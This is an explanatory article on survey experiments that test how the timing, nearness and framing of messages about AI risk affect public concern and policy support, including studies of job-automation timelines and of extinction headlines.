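# Survey experiments on near, local and personal messages about AI risk

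## How message experiments measure a change in concern

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different texts, images or questions, then compare their later answers. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have used this method to study how people react to descriptions of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers range from present harms, such as job loss, discrimination and disinformation, to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. A writer can set almost any of them in 2028 or 2055, nearby or overseas. Many people expect the nearer version to worry readers more and make them want more regulation, and an experiment can test this.

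### One text, one change at a time

Take an invented vignette, a short text describing a situation, in which researchers change one detail and leave the rest alone.

| Version | What the respondent reads |
|---|---|
| Distant | By 2055, an AI system that runs a hospital in another country will make a mistake that harms a patient. |
| Sooner | By **2028**, an AI system that runs a hospital in another country will make a mistake that harms a patient. |
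| Closer to home | By 2055, an AI system that runs **the hospital nearest your home** will make a mistake that harms a patient. |
| Personal | By 2055, an AI system that runs a hospital in another country will make a mistake that harms **a relative of yours who is a patient there**. |
| Concrete | By 2055, an AI system that runs a hospital in another country will **give a patient ten times the intended dose of a heart drug**. |

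Software randomly assigns each respondent to a group, called an arm, which determines the version they see. One arm, the control group, reads nothing or something neutral. Random assignment spreads people who already worry about AI roughly equally across the arms, so a difference between arms that is too large to be chance must come from the text. If respondents chose what to read, those already worried might pick the alarming version, and researchers couldn't tell whether the text had any effect.

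Changing one detail in a message may change several of a reader's beliefs, or none. An event dated 2028 may sound more certain, as well as nearer, than one dated 2055, and a tenfold overdose sounds deadlier than "a mistake". Researchers therefore add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the message changed the intended belief. For the dates, it might be "In what year do you expect this to happen?" If participants in the 2028 and 2055 groups give the same years, the message did not shift their expected date, and equal worry in the two groups is not evidence against the idea that nearness matters.

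Good studies are also preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. If a study makes 20 comparisons and there are no real effects, the usual 5% threshold will still produce about one "significant" result on average. Without preregistration, researchers could choose that result as their main outcome after seeing the data.

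In *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025), an Australian bank emailed 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone areas about protecting their property, and half of the emails mentioned the homeowner's own suburb. The registered plan listed visits to an information page as a primary outcome, but the bank's system missed some visits, so the researchers made clicks on the link their main measure instead. Because they had registered the plan, readers can see the switch and judge it. The emails that mentioned the suburb got more clicks (62 against 31) and more recorded visits (19 against 4) than the others, so the switch looks harmless.

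### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far off an event feels. *Climate Change From a Distance*, a paper on how people perceive climate change, breaks it into when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. The experiments test the prediction that people worry more about a danger, and support more policy against it, when it feels nearer in any of these ways.

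Much of this work starts from construal level theory, which holds that people think of distant things in abstract outline and of near things in concrete detail. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions and found effects close to zero. Distance in time made thinking more abstract by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. (The standard deviation measures how spread out answers are, and dividing by it lets researchers compare effects across different scales.) The effect was 0.04 for distance in space, compared with 0.55 originally, and 0.03 for unlikelihood. Social distance at first appeared to have the opposite effect, but this also fell close to zero once the researchers corrected for how pleasant the answer options sounded.

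Defenders of the theory replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They attribute the replication's results to inattentive participants, poor translations, weak or confusing manipulations, and manipulation checks that did not test the actual manipulation. They also report a new study in which distance in time does have an effect. This dispute is about abstract thinking, and Calderon and colleagues did not measure worry or policy support, so a nearer danger may still worry people more for a simpler reason, such as self-interest. After the replication, though, that cannot be inferred from the theory and needs to be tested directly.

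### Four outcomes

Concern is how worried respondents say they are, or how likely or serious they judge a harm to be. Policy support is agreement with a specific government measure, such as a rule that hospitals must test AI systems before using them. An intention to act is a respondent's statement that they would do something, such as sign a petition or write to a representative. Observed action is what researchers see people do.

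The largest relevant study gives little support for the idea that action follows if concern is strong enough. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven climate messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. They measured four outcomes separately. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The belief measure included agreement that climate change seriously threatens humanity. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Messages that induced negative emotions raised willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%.

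The last outcome was a task that required effort. Participants could complete up to eight pages of tedious number-screening, and each finished page paid for a real tree. No exercise increased the number of trees compared with the control group, and several, including the one that reduced psychological distance, seemed to lower it. This may be partly because the exercises with negative effects were also the longest, and people will spend only so much time on a survey. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five exercises increased tree planting, but the one that reduced psychological distance did not.

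The same gap between opinions and actions appears among groups that already disagree. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, found that liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but found no statistically significant difference in tree planting.

Nearness may still affect behaviour. In the Australian emails, including the suburb's name doubled the click rate, and these were real clicks by people who did not think they were answering a survey. But the rate only rose from 0.48% to 0.96%, and a click does not show that someone went on to clear their gutters.

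A message can make a risk feel more personal without changing policy opinions much. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI writing tool that co-wrote stories with participants about their own lives under a policy failure. One experiment was about cuts to science funding, which in the story delayed the participant's specialist appointment by 14 months. The other was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with an expert-written story on the same issue, the tool made the problem feel closer by similar amounts, 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Policy attitudes moved by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. The researchers had expected a larger shift on satellites, the less polarising topic. However, they had also replaced two attitude questions with seven sliders between the experiments, which may explain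 some of the difference.

### Three comparisons

"The message raised concern" can mean three different things, depending on the comparison behind it.

Comparing people who read a message with people who read none estimates whether the message has any effect. Comparing two messages with each other estimates which works better, but cannot show that either works better than no message. MaxDiff, a ranking method in which respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from small sets, has the same limit because some message always ranks first, even if none has any effect.

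Ashkinaze and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison at once by adding a control group that used the same writing tool on unrelated subjects, such as meeting a celebrity. For science funding, the personalised story beat the expert's story by 0.16 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. Its lead over the unrelated writing was only 0.10, which was not significant, so the comparison with the expert's story alone would overstate its effect.

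In the remaining design, researchers survey the same people before and after a message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event in March 2026 at which Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

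The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the setting. The audience members had chosen to come, had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker, and could guess how he hoped their views would change. Kestin and Soares list self-selection and social pressure among the study's limitations.

Asking people the same question twice is much more useful when a randomly assigned control group also answers twice. Researchers can then use each person's first answer to account for much of the ordinary variation between people, which lets them detect smaller effects. However, some respondents will notice the repeated question and either stick to their first answer or guess what the researchers want.

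### How small an effect can a study see?

Suppose 2,440 people take part, split equally into four arms of 610, and the outcome is a yes/no question to which about half say yes. Even if the messages do nothing, the arms will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that chance difference is the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ )

Here p is the share saying yes and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two arms. With p = 0.5 and 610 people in each:

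SE = √( 0.25/610 + 0.25/610 ) = 0.0286, or 2.86 percentage points

The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × 2.86 = 5.6 points. So if 50% of the control group and 51% of the message arm say yes, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 6.6 points.

Planning a study takes a stricter number. Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect that this study can detect with 80% power is:

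(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.86 = 8.0 percentage points

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. If answers to a yes/no question split evenly, their standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 8 points is 0.16 standard deviations.

That is a large effect for a paragraph of text. If a message raises support by 4 points, which a campaign might be very pleased with, a study of this size will miss the effect about seven times in ten. Detecting it with 80% power would take four times as many people, nearly 10,000. When a study of this size does find a significant positive result, it will overestimate the 4-point effect, because only observed differences above 5.6 points count as significant.

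The smallest detectable effect rises to about 11 points when the analysis covers only half the sample, such as one party's voters. An experiment can show that a message works better on one half than on the other only if the two effects differ by at least about 16 points.

These figures are also a best case, because they assume a simple random sample. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people with a margin of error of 2.9 points for a single percentage. The formula for a simple random sample gives 2.1 points. Most of the difference comes from weighting the answers to match the population. With equally heavy weighting, the smallest effect an experiment could reliably detect would be about 11 points instead of 8.

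A null result from 610 people per arm makes a large effect unlikely but leaves open a modest one in either direction. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need to say beforehand what size would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. Nobel and Hiscox applied this test to email openings, which were 54.9% with the suburb's name and 53.2% without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the interval was too wide to call the effect negligible, so they reported the result as inconclusive. Many null results that people read as "no effect" are also inconclusive.

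### Ceiling effects, and where American opinion stands

When most of the control group already gives the top answer, even a good message can produce little measurable change, which researchers call a ceiling effect. This happened in the 63-country climate study, where average belief was already 85.7% and many of the exercises worked best on people who had been unsure.

On several AI questions, Americans in late 2026 are close to that position. Labow reports that in September's AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from the same month in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Support for policies can be even higher. In Quinnipiac University Poll's own release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),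 91% think it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

If the four-arm study above used the guardrails question, the smallest detectable effect would shrink to roughly 4 points, because answers near 91% vary less. But only 9 points would be left to gain, so a message would have to win over nearly half of the remaining respondents to be reliably detected.

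How much room a message has to raise concern depends greatly on what researchers ask. Only 38% in the Quinnipiac poll were "very" concerned about human survival, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The room also depends on whom researchers ask. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. If a message raises concern more among Republicans, it may suit them better, or more of them may simply have had room to become more concerned. Finer scales help somewhat, which is partly why Ashkinaze and colleagues chose 0–100 sliders for their satellite experiment.

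Public opinion looked quite different on at least some questions when the earliest AI message experiments were run. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. Yet 70% already wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Messages in 2023 therefore had much more room to increase worry than to increase support for regulation.

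That 72% and the 73% of 2026 don't show that opinion flipped, because worrying in daily life is different from being concerned when a pollster brings up human survival. A fairer comparison is with a 2023 YouGov question about AI ending the human race, cited by Rethink Priorities, on which 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That still points to a large rise, though the wording and sampling differ. Pew Research Center has repeated one question since 2021. The share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. By that measure, the public was equally concerned before a message tested in 2023 and one tested in 2026.

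## Telling people that AI will take jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that AI could replace workers in many occupations by 2026, gave others the year 2030 or 2060, and compared how worried the groups were. This is the most direct test so far of whether a near date makes a risk from AI more worrying. The *Journal of Politics* published it in 2025, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) includes the abstract. The texts were about job loss, not extinction or any other catastrophe, and a date may affect worry about those differently.

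### The texts and the questions

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three vignettes about "transformative AI", meaning AI able to replace human workers in a wide range of occupations. Experts in the vignettes predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could lead to such AI by 2026 in one version, 2030 in another and 2060 in the third. The occupations ranged from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses, according to UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

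The release describes the control group only as receiving no timeline. If that group read nothing about AI, comparing it with the other groups measures the effect of the whole text, including the experts and the list of occupations. Only comparisons among the three groups given a date isolate the effect of the year.

Even those comparisons do not perfectly isolate the effect of how soon the harm comes, because the date also changes whom it affects. In March 2024 the dates were roughly two, six and 36 years away, and someone aged 30 at the time will be 66 in 2060. For most adults, the 2026 forecast could therefore be about their own jobs, but the 2060 forecast was about other people's.

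After reading, respondents estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on policies including universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, money for retraining, and more funding for AI research. The questions about expected dates also served as a manipulation check.

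| Outcome | Nearer dates against later ones | All dated texts against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | No meaningful change | Somewhat sooner |
| Worry about job loss | No general increase | Modest increase |
| Support for basic income, limits on automation and retraining | No general increase | No change detected |

The abstract does not mention research funding, but the release describes overall policy preferences as essentially unchanged. Neither reports a result for confidence.

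Both accounts give the direction of the effects without estimates or confidence intervals, but the sample size limits what the study could have detected. With four equal arms and a yes/no question, a comparison between two arms reliably detects only differences of about 8 percentage points or more. Pooling the dated texts compares 1,830 readers with 610 in the control group, which lowers the standard error to 2.3 points and the smallest reliably detectable effect to 6.5. To be statistically significant, a difference must reach about 4.6 points in the pooled comparison and 5.6 for a single arm. The pooled comparison's greater precision may fully explain why it found a rise in worry when most of the separate arms showed no clear one.

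### Conflicting accounts of the effect on worry

The press release is inconsistent about worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. It later reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant dates, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss.

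According to both the abstract and the later passages, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern, and this is the more reliable account. "Slightly more anxious" probably refers to the pooled rise, or to small rises in the 2026 and 2030 groups that were not statistically significant on their own.

The 2026 and 2030 texts probably raised worry a little too. Suppose worry was measured with a yes/no question and only the 2060 text had any effect. The pooled effect would then be a third of the 2060 effect, so the 2060 text would have had to raise worry by about 14 percentage points for the pooled result to be significant. An effect that large from one short text would have been the study's main finding.

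The release leaves out the period that the worry about job loss covered. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, an outside account of the study, it was the next decade. This makes the 2060 result stranger, because that decade ends in 2034, 26 years before the date the text gave for transformative AI. Readers who took the 2060 date literally had no particular reason to fear for jobs in the next ten years, yet the 2060 arm was the only one in which that worry clearly rose.

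ScienceBlog makes the stronger claim that the 2060 forecast produced more worry than the 2026 one. That doesn't follow from one forecast having a statistically significant effect and the other not. If the 2060 text had raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 text by 4, only the first effect would be significant, but chance could easily explain the 2-point gap between them.

The 2060 result could also be a fluke. Menon and Zhang measured at least eight outcomes. Comparing three arms with the control group on eight outcomes takes 24 tests, enough to expect about one significant result by chance. The pooled rise is some evidence against chance, but it is not independent of the 2060 result, because the 2060 readers make up a third of the pooled group.

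### Was 2026 too soon to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible, because in early 2024 a nurse or a teacher could see little sign at work that a machine would be doing their job within two years.

*The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, a vignette study about robots that care for people who need nursing, points out that care by a robot today might seem overly futuristic, and that an implausible scenario can distract participants from the details the researchers want to vary. This is a reason to set such scenarios further in the future, and to expect that a text saying AI will take jobs by a very early date will sometimes work less well than the same text with a later one.

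However, Menon and Zhang did not test whether people believed the forecasts, and the release lists the credibility of expert forecasts among the things their design left out. They could have tested this with one more question, such as "How likely is it that these experts are right?" If people who read the 2026 forecast had given much lower answers than those who read the 2060 forecast, the explanation would have real support.

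Credibility also explains only the weak response to the 2026 forecast. Readers who believed the 2060 forecast should seemingly have worried less about the next ten years. Perhaps people assume that jobs disappear gradually, so that full automation by 2060 means some losses by 2034.

A climate experiment produced a similarly odd result. According to *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a systematic review, Rickard and colleagues gave 376 young adults in New York State and Singapore one of six short stories, set in New York City or Singapore and dated 2020, 2047 or 2066. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* reports that conservatives in the United States supported climate policy more when New York became potentially unlivable by 2066 rather than by 2020 or 2047.

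Conservatives might have found 2066 easier to believe, or found it easier to back a policy that did not seem to require much of them yet. Neither explanation deserves much weight, because only 193 participants were in New York State, about 32 per story, and only some of them were conservatives.

### What the public already expected

The effect of a stated date depends on what readers already believed. If most Americans already thought that AI would replace workers by about 2026, they learned nothing new from the 2026 text, and a null result would be unsurprising.

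Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 2018 survey in which 2,000 Americans estimated the probability that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by each of three years. In 2023 the nonprofit Sentience Institute asked Americans when several kinds of advanced AI would arrive, and published the answers in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses the same data, gives the sample as 1,099 people. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 whether various changes would happen and, if so, when. The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which compares the public with AI experts and with superforecasters, people who have strong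 forecasting records.

| Survey | Development | Public's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | Machines beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Median probability 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2 years away |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | Human-level AI; superintelligence | Median 5 years away for each |
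| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | AI causes a very large increase in unemployment | 9% within 5 years, 28% within 10, 59% never |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots do all jobs as well as humans | 5% within 5 years, 13% within 10, 72% never |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI completes software tasks that take an expert 8 hours, with 80% success | Median 2037 |

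The earliest and latest dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment, 2026 and 2060, are close to earlier forecasts by the American public and AI researchers. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the report chapter on the 2018 survey's forecasts, estimates the public's forecast by fitting a curve to each respondent's three probabilities and averaging the curves. By this method, the public gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. The same method gave 2061 for AI researchers, who had answered an earlier survey with a stricter definition.

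The Swedish answers suggest the opposite. Most Swedes in 2024 thought that AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, so a text saying that AI would replace workers in 2026 would have contradicted their beliefs about what AI could ever do, as well as when.

National differences may explain some of this gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. Fors Connolly and colleagues let people answer that a change would not happen, and many did. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities, so a sceptic had to enter a very low number three times. The Sentience Institute did not define its terms, so some people who said artificial general intelligence was two years away may have been thinking of something like a better ChatGPT. Wording affects experts' answers too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform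 humans at all tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116.

The public sometimes expects AI progress later than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the software milestone in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028, while the public expected it in 2037. The public's median forecast was that AI would manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but a model passed that mark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

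The Swedish questions are closest to Menon and Zhang's vignette in subject and date, though only a quarter of those invited took part. The best evidence would be the dates that Menon and Zhang's control group gave, because those respondents answered the same questions in the same month.

The results also seem to contradict the idea that Americans already expected change soon. People who expected automation by 2026 or 2028 should have found the 2060 text reassuring, so the group that read it should have worried less than the control group, but it worried more.

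A mixture of readers fits the results better. Suppose half of them expect automation within a few years and half think it will never come. The 2060 text reassures the first half and alarms the second. The first half learns little from the 2026 text, and many in the second half find it absurd. Average worry could then be similar across the arms. People who think automation will never come would learn from any of the vignettes that experts expect it, and they may find this easier to accept when the date is later. Worry would then rise modestly with the dated texts but not increase steadily as the date came nearer, which is roughly what Menon and Zhang found. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask respondents what they expect before they read anything, then analyse the believers and the sceptics separately, with far more than 610 people per arm.

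### Did respondents take in the year?

A small experiment in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, described in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time*, varied the time frame in a question about jobs. Respondents said whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. The question specified 10 years for some respondents, 20 or 50 years for others, and no time frame for a control group. Agreement seemed to rise slightly with longer time frames, but the differences were not statistically significant, and about a quarter of each group answered "don't know".

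The researchers found this puzzling, since AI should be able to do more of today's jobs as time goes on. They suggested that people expect upheaval in the coming decade and then expect institutions to adapt. Another possibility is that many respondents paid little attention to the date. In the same survey, each person gave probabilities of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 2038 and 2068, and the median rose from 54% for 2028 to 88% for 2068. People do respond to dates when they can compare several, which respondents who see only one cannot do.

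The two questions cover different subjects, so this is only suggestive. But Menon and Zhang's respondents also saw one date each, and some may have remembered the software engineers and nurses but forgotten the year. Asking respondents at the end of the survey to recall the date would show how many had forgotten it.

### What the null result can show about belief

According to the release, shorter timelines did not meaningfully change respondents' estimates of when job losses would come, even though the dates in the texts were up to 34 years apart.

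This limits what the experiment can show. If a message works by changing the expected date, its effect on worry is a product:

difference in worry = (years by which the expected date moves) × (extra worry per year nearer)

A null result in this study could mean that nearness has no effect on worry, or that the messages changed people's expectations too little for the effect to show. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 2026 readers expect automation one year sooner, on average, than the 2060 readers do, and each year nearer adds 1 percentage point to the share who are worried. The groups would differ by 1 point, far inside the study's 5.6-point margin of error, so the result would be null. Yet convincing people that automation was coming 20 years sooner would raise the share who were worried by 20 points.

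Dividing the difference in worry by the shift in the expected date doesn't help. A difference of 1 point, give or take 5.6, over a one-year shift gives a range from 4.6 points less worry per year of shift to 6.6 points more. For a 20-year shift, that range covers every possible result. The division also assumes that the text affects worry only through the expected date. That assumption is wrong if readers find the date unbelievable and therefore distrust the experts and discount the rest of the text.

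Averages of expected dates also leave out people who answer "never", because they give no year. If a text persuades some of them that automation might come in 2070, the average can move later even though everyone who changed their mind now thinks automation more likely. It is better to ask for the probability of an event within a fixed period. For example, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

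In the release, Menon and Zhang conclude that people "don't dramatically revise their expectations or demand new policies". That fairly describes how people respond to one short text, and it is useful to anyone writing such texts, since writers control only the date they state, not what readers believe. The abstract also connects the null results to earlier research in which making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase their support for policies against it. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of feeling closer to a risk, because most respondents probably never felt much closer to it.

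The result for policy is even less informative. Suppose the pooled texts raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations, about the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and each standard deviation of extra worry raises policy support by 0.3. Policy support would then rise by 0.04 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a yes/no question. Detecting that reliably would take roughly eleven times as many people, so we would expect a null result even if worry does increase policy support. But Zhang's 2022 paper, subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences", also reports a null result.

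### Other experiments, and a date for catastrophe

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to randomise the date of an AI catastrophe or repeat Menon and Zhang's design. Newer experiments on AI and jobs mostly vary something other than an arrival date, as in the following two plans. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to give about 3,500 to 4,000 people, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, information on one of six topics, such as job disruption or privacy.

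*Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment that might be relevant here, studies how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. Its intervention period ran from July 2025 to September 2026. The researchers are keeping the design private until they finish so that participants cannot find out what it tests.

Kestin and Soares asked an audience for its views on existential risk before and after a talk, but they did not randomly assign people to hear different dates. One study in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* randomly varied whether the existential risk from climate change lay in the close or distant future and how politically risky activism was, then measured willingness to take part in collective action. An experiment on AI could use almost the same design.

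The results for job loss are a poor guide to what a similar experiment on extinction would find. A worker who will have retired by 2060 has no job to lose that year, but may well have children and grandchildren whom extinction would kill. A late date therefore removes much less of the personal stake in extinction than in job loss, so the date might matter less. But people may find extinction within two years even harder to believe than mass automation within two years, which would further weaken the message with the nearest date.

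A repeat of the jobs experiment in 2027 would need to use 2029, 2033 and 2063 to keep the original distances. Its respondents would also start with different views. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports rising concern among young adults, including about jobs, and workers in Hartley and colleagues' paper already put their chance of losing their own job within two years at one in five, on average. More respondents would probably believe the nearest date than in 2024, and fewer would learn anything new from it.

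## Headlines about extinction and headlines about present harms

Menon and Zhang varied the date of a single danger, job loss. In the news, the near and distant dangers of AI are usually different ones, such as biased decisions now and human extinction later. Some critics argue that stories about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI is already causing, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, a campaign about extinction makes people care less about bias, disinformation and lost jobs.

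Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. They found little sign of this among 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People worried more about present harms than about extinction, but this doesn't show that messages about present harms persuade better.

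### What the distraction hypothesis claims

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about risk. AlgorithmWatch makes a milder argument in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets while existing models already need governing.

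The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a comment quoted in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, separates two versions of the distraction hypothesis, one about individual opinions and one about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He used to make the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. He thinks the evidence has gone against both versions, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, despite being generally unwilling to cooperate.

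Others consider the version about institutions unresolved. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, point out that the President of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on existential risk, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI. These events show that the extinction narrative reached policymakers, but not that present harms got less attention as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem with the claim that talk of extinction fuelled investment in AI. ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which could have caused the talk.

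A survey experiment can test whether headlines about extinction distract individuals from present harms, but not whether they distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, interprets Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

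### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The first, in February, had 3,000 American respondents. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

Each experiment had four groups. One saw five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence ("extinction headlines"). Another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

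Respondents then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The present harms that worried them most included ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. The researchers asked about three things:

- Capability: how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, on a scale of 1 to 5 in Study 1, and on scales of both 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 in Study 3.
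- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years, from 1 to 10, in Studies 2 and 3.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened, from 1 to 10, in Studies 2 and 3.

After Study 1, the researchers noticed a flaw in the capability question. Someone can think AI is capable of causing a disaster but probably never will, and respondents could give only one number for both judgements. The researchers added the other two questions for this reason.

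The article gives numerical estimates for the extinction headlines only. Each figure below is the change in the average rating, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and a dash means the article gives no estimate.

| What respondents rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
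| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough to expect three or four significant results by chance alone.

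Extinction headlines clearly made AI seem more capable of existential harm. The rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to about one respondent in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. But this result comes from the ambiguous capability question, and the article gives no estimates of whether the headlines made existential harm seem more serious or more likely within ten years. "Raised concern about catastrophe" is a fair summary only if concern includes thinking that AI could cause one.

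### Did concern about present harms fall?

Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive. If anything, people who had just read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing bias and job losses. Alarm about one danger from a technology may make people worry more about others. Or the headlines may have made AI sound powerful, in which case some headlines about its benefits might have the same effect.

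Study 3 is also large enough to say something stronger than "no significant fall". The article gives p-values, from which we can work out approximate confidence intervals. For impact, the effect is 0.11 and the p-value of 0.45 corresponds to an effect 0.76 times its standard error:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.76 ≈ 0.145

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145, or from −0.17 to +0.39

The same calculation gives −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. So in Study 3 the extinction headlines probably did not lower any of these ratings by more than about a fifth of a point.

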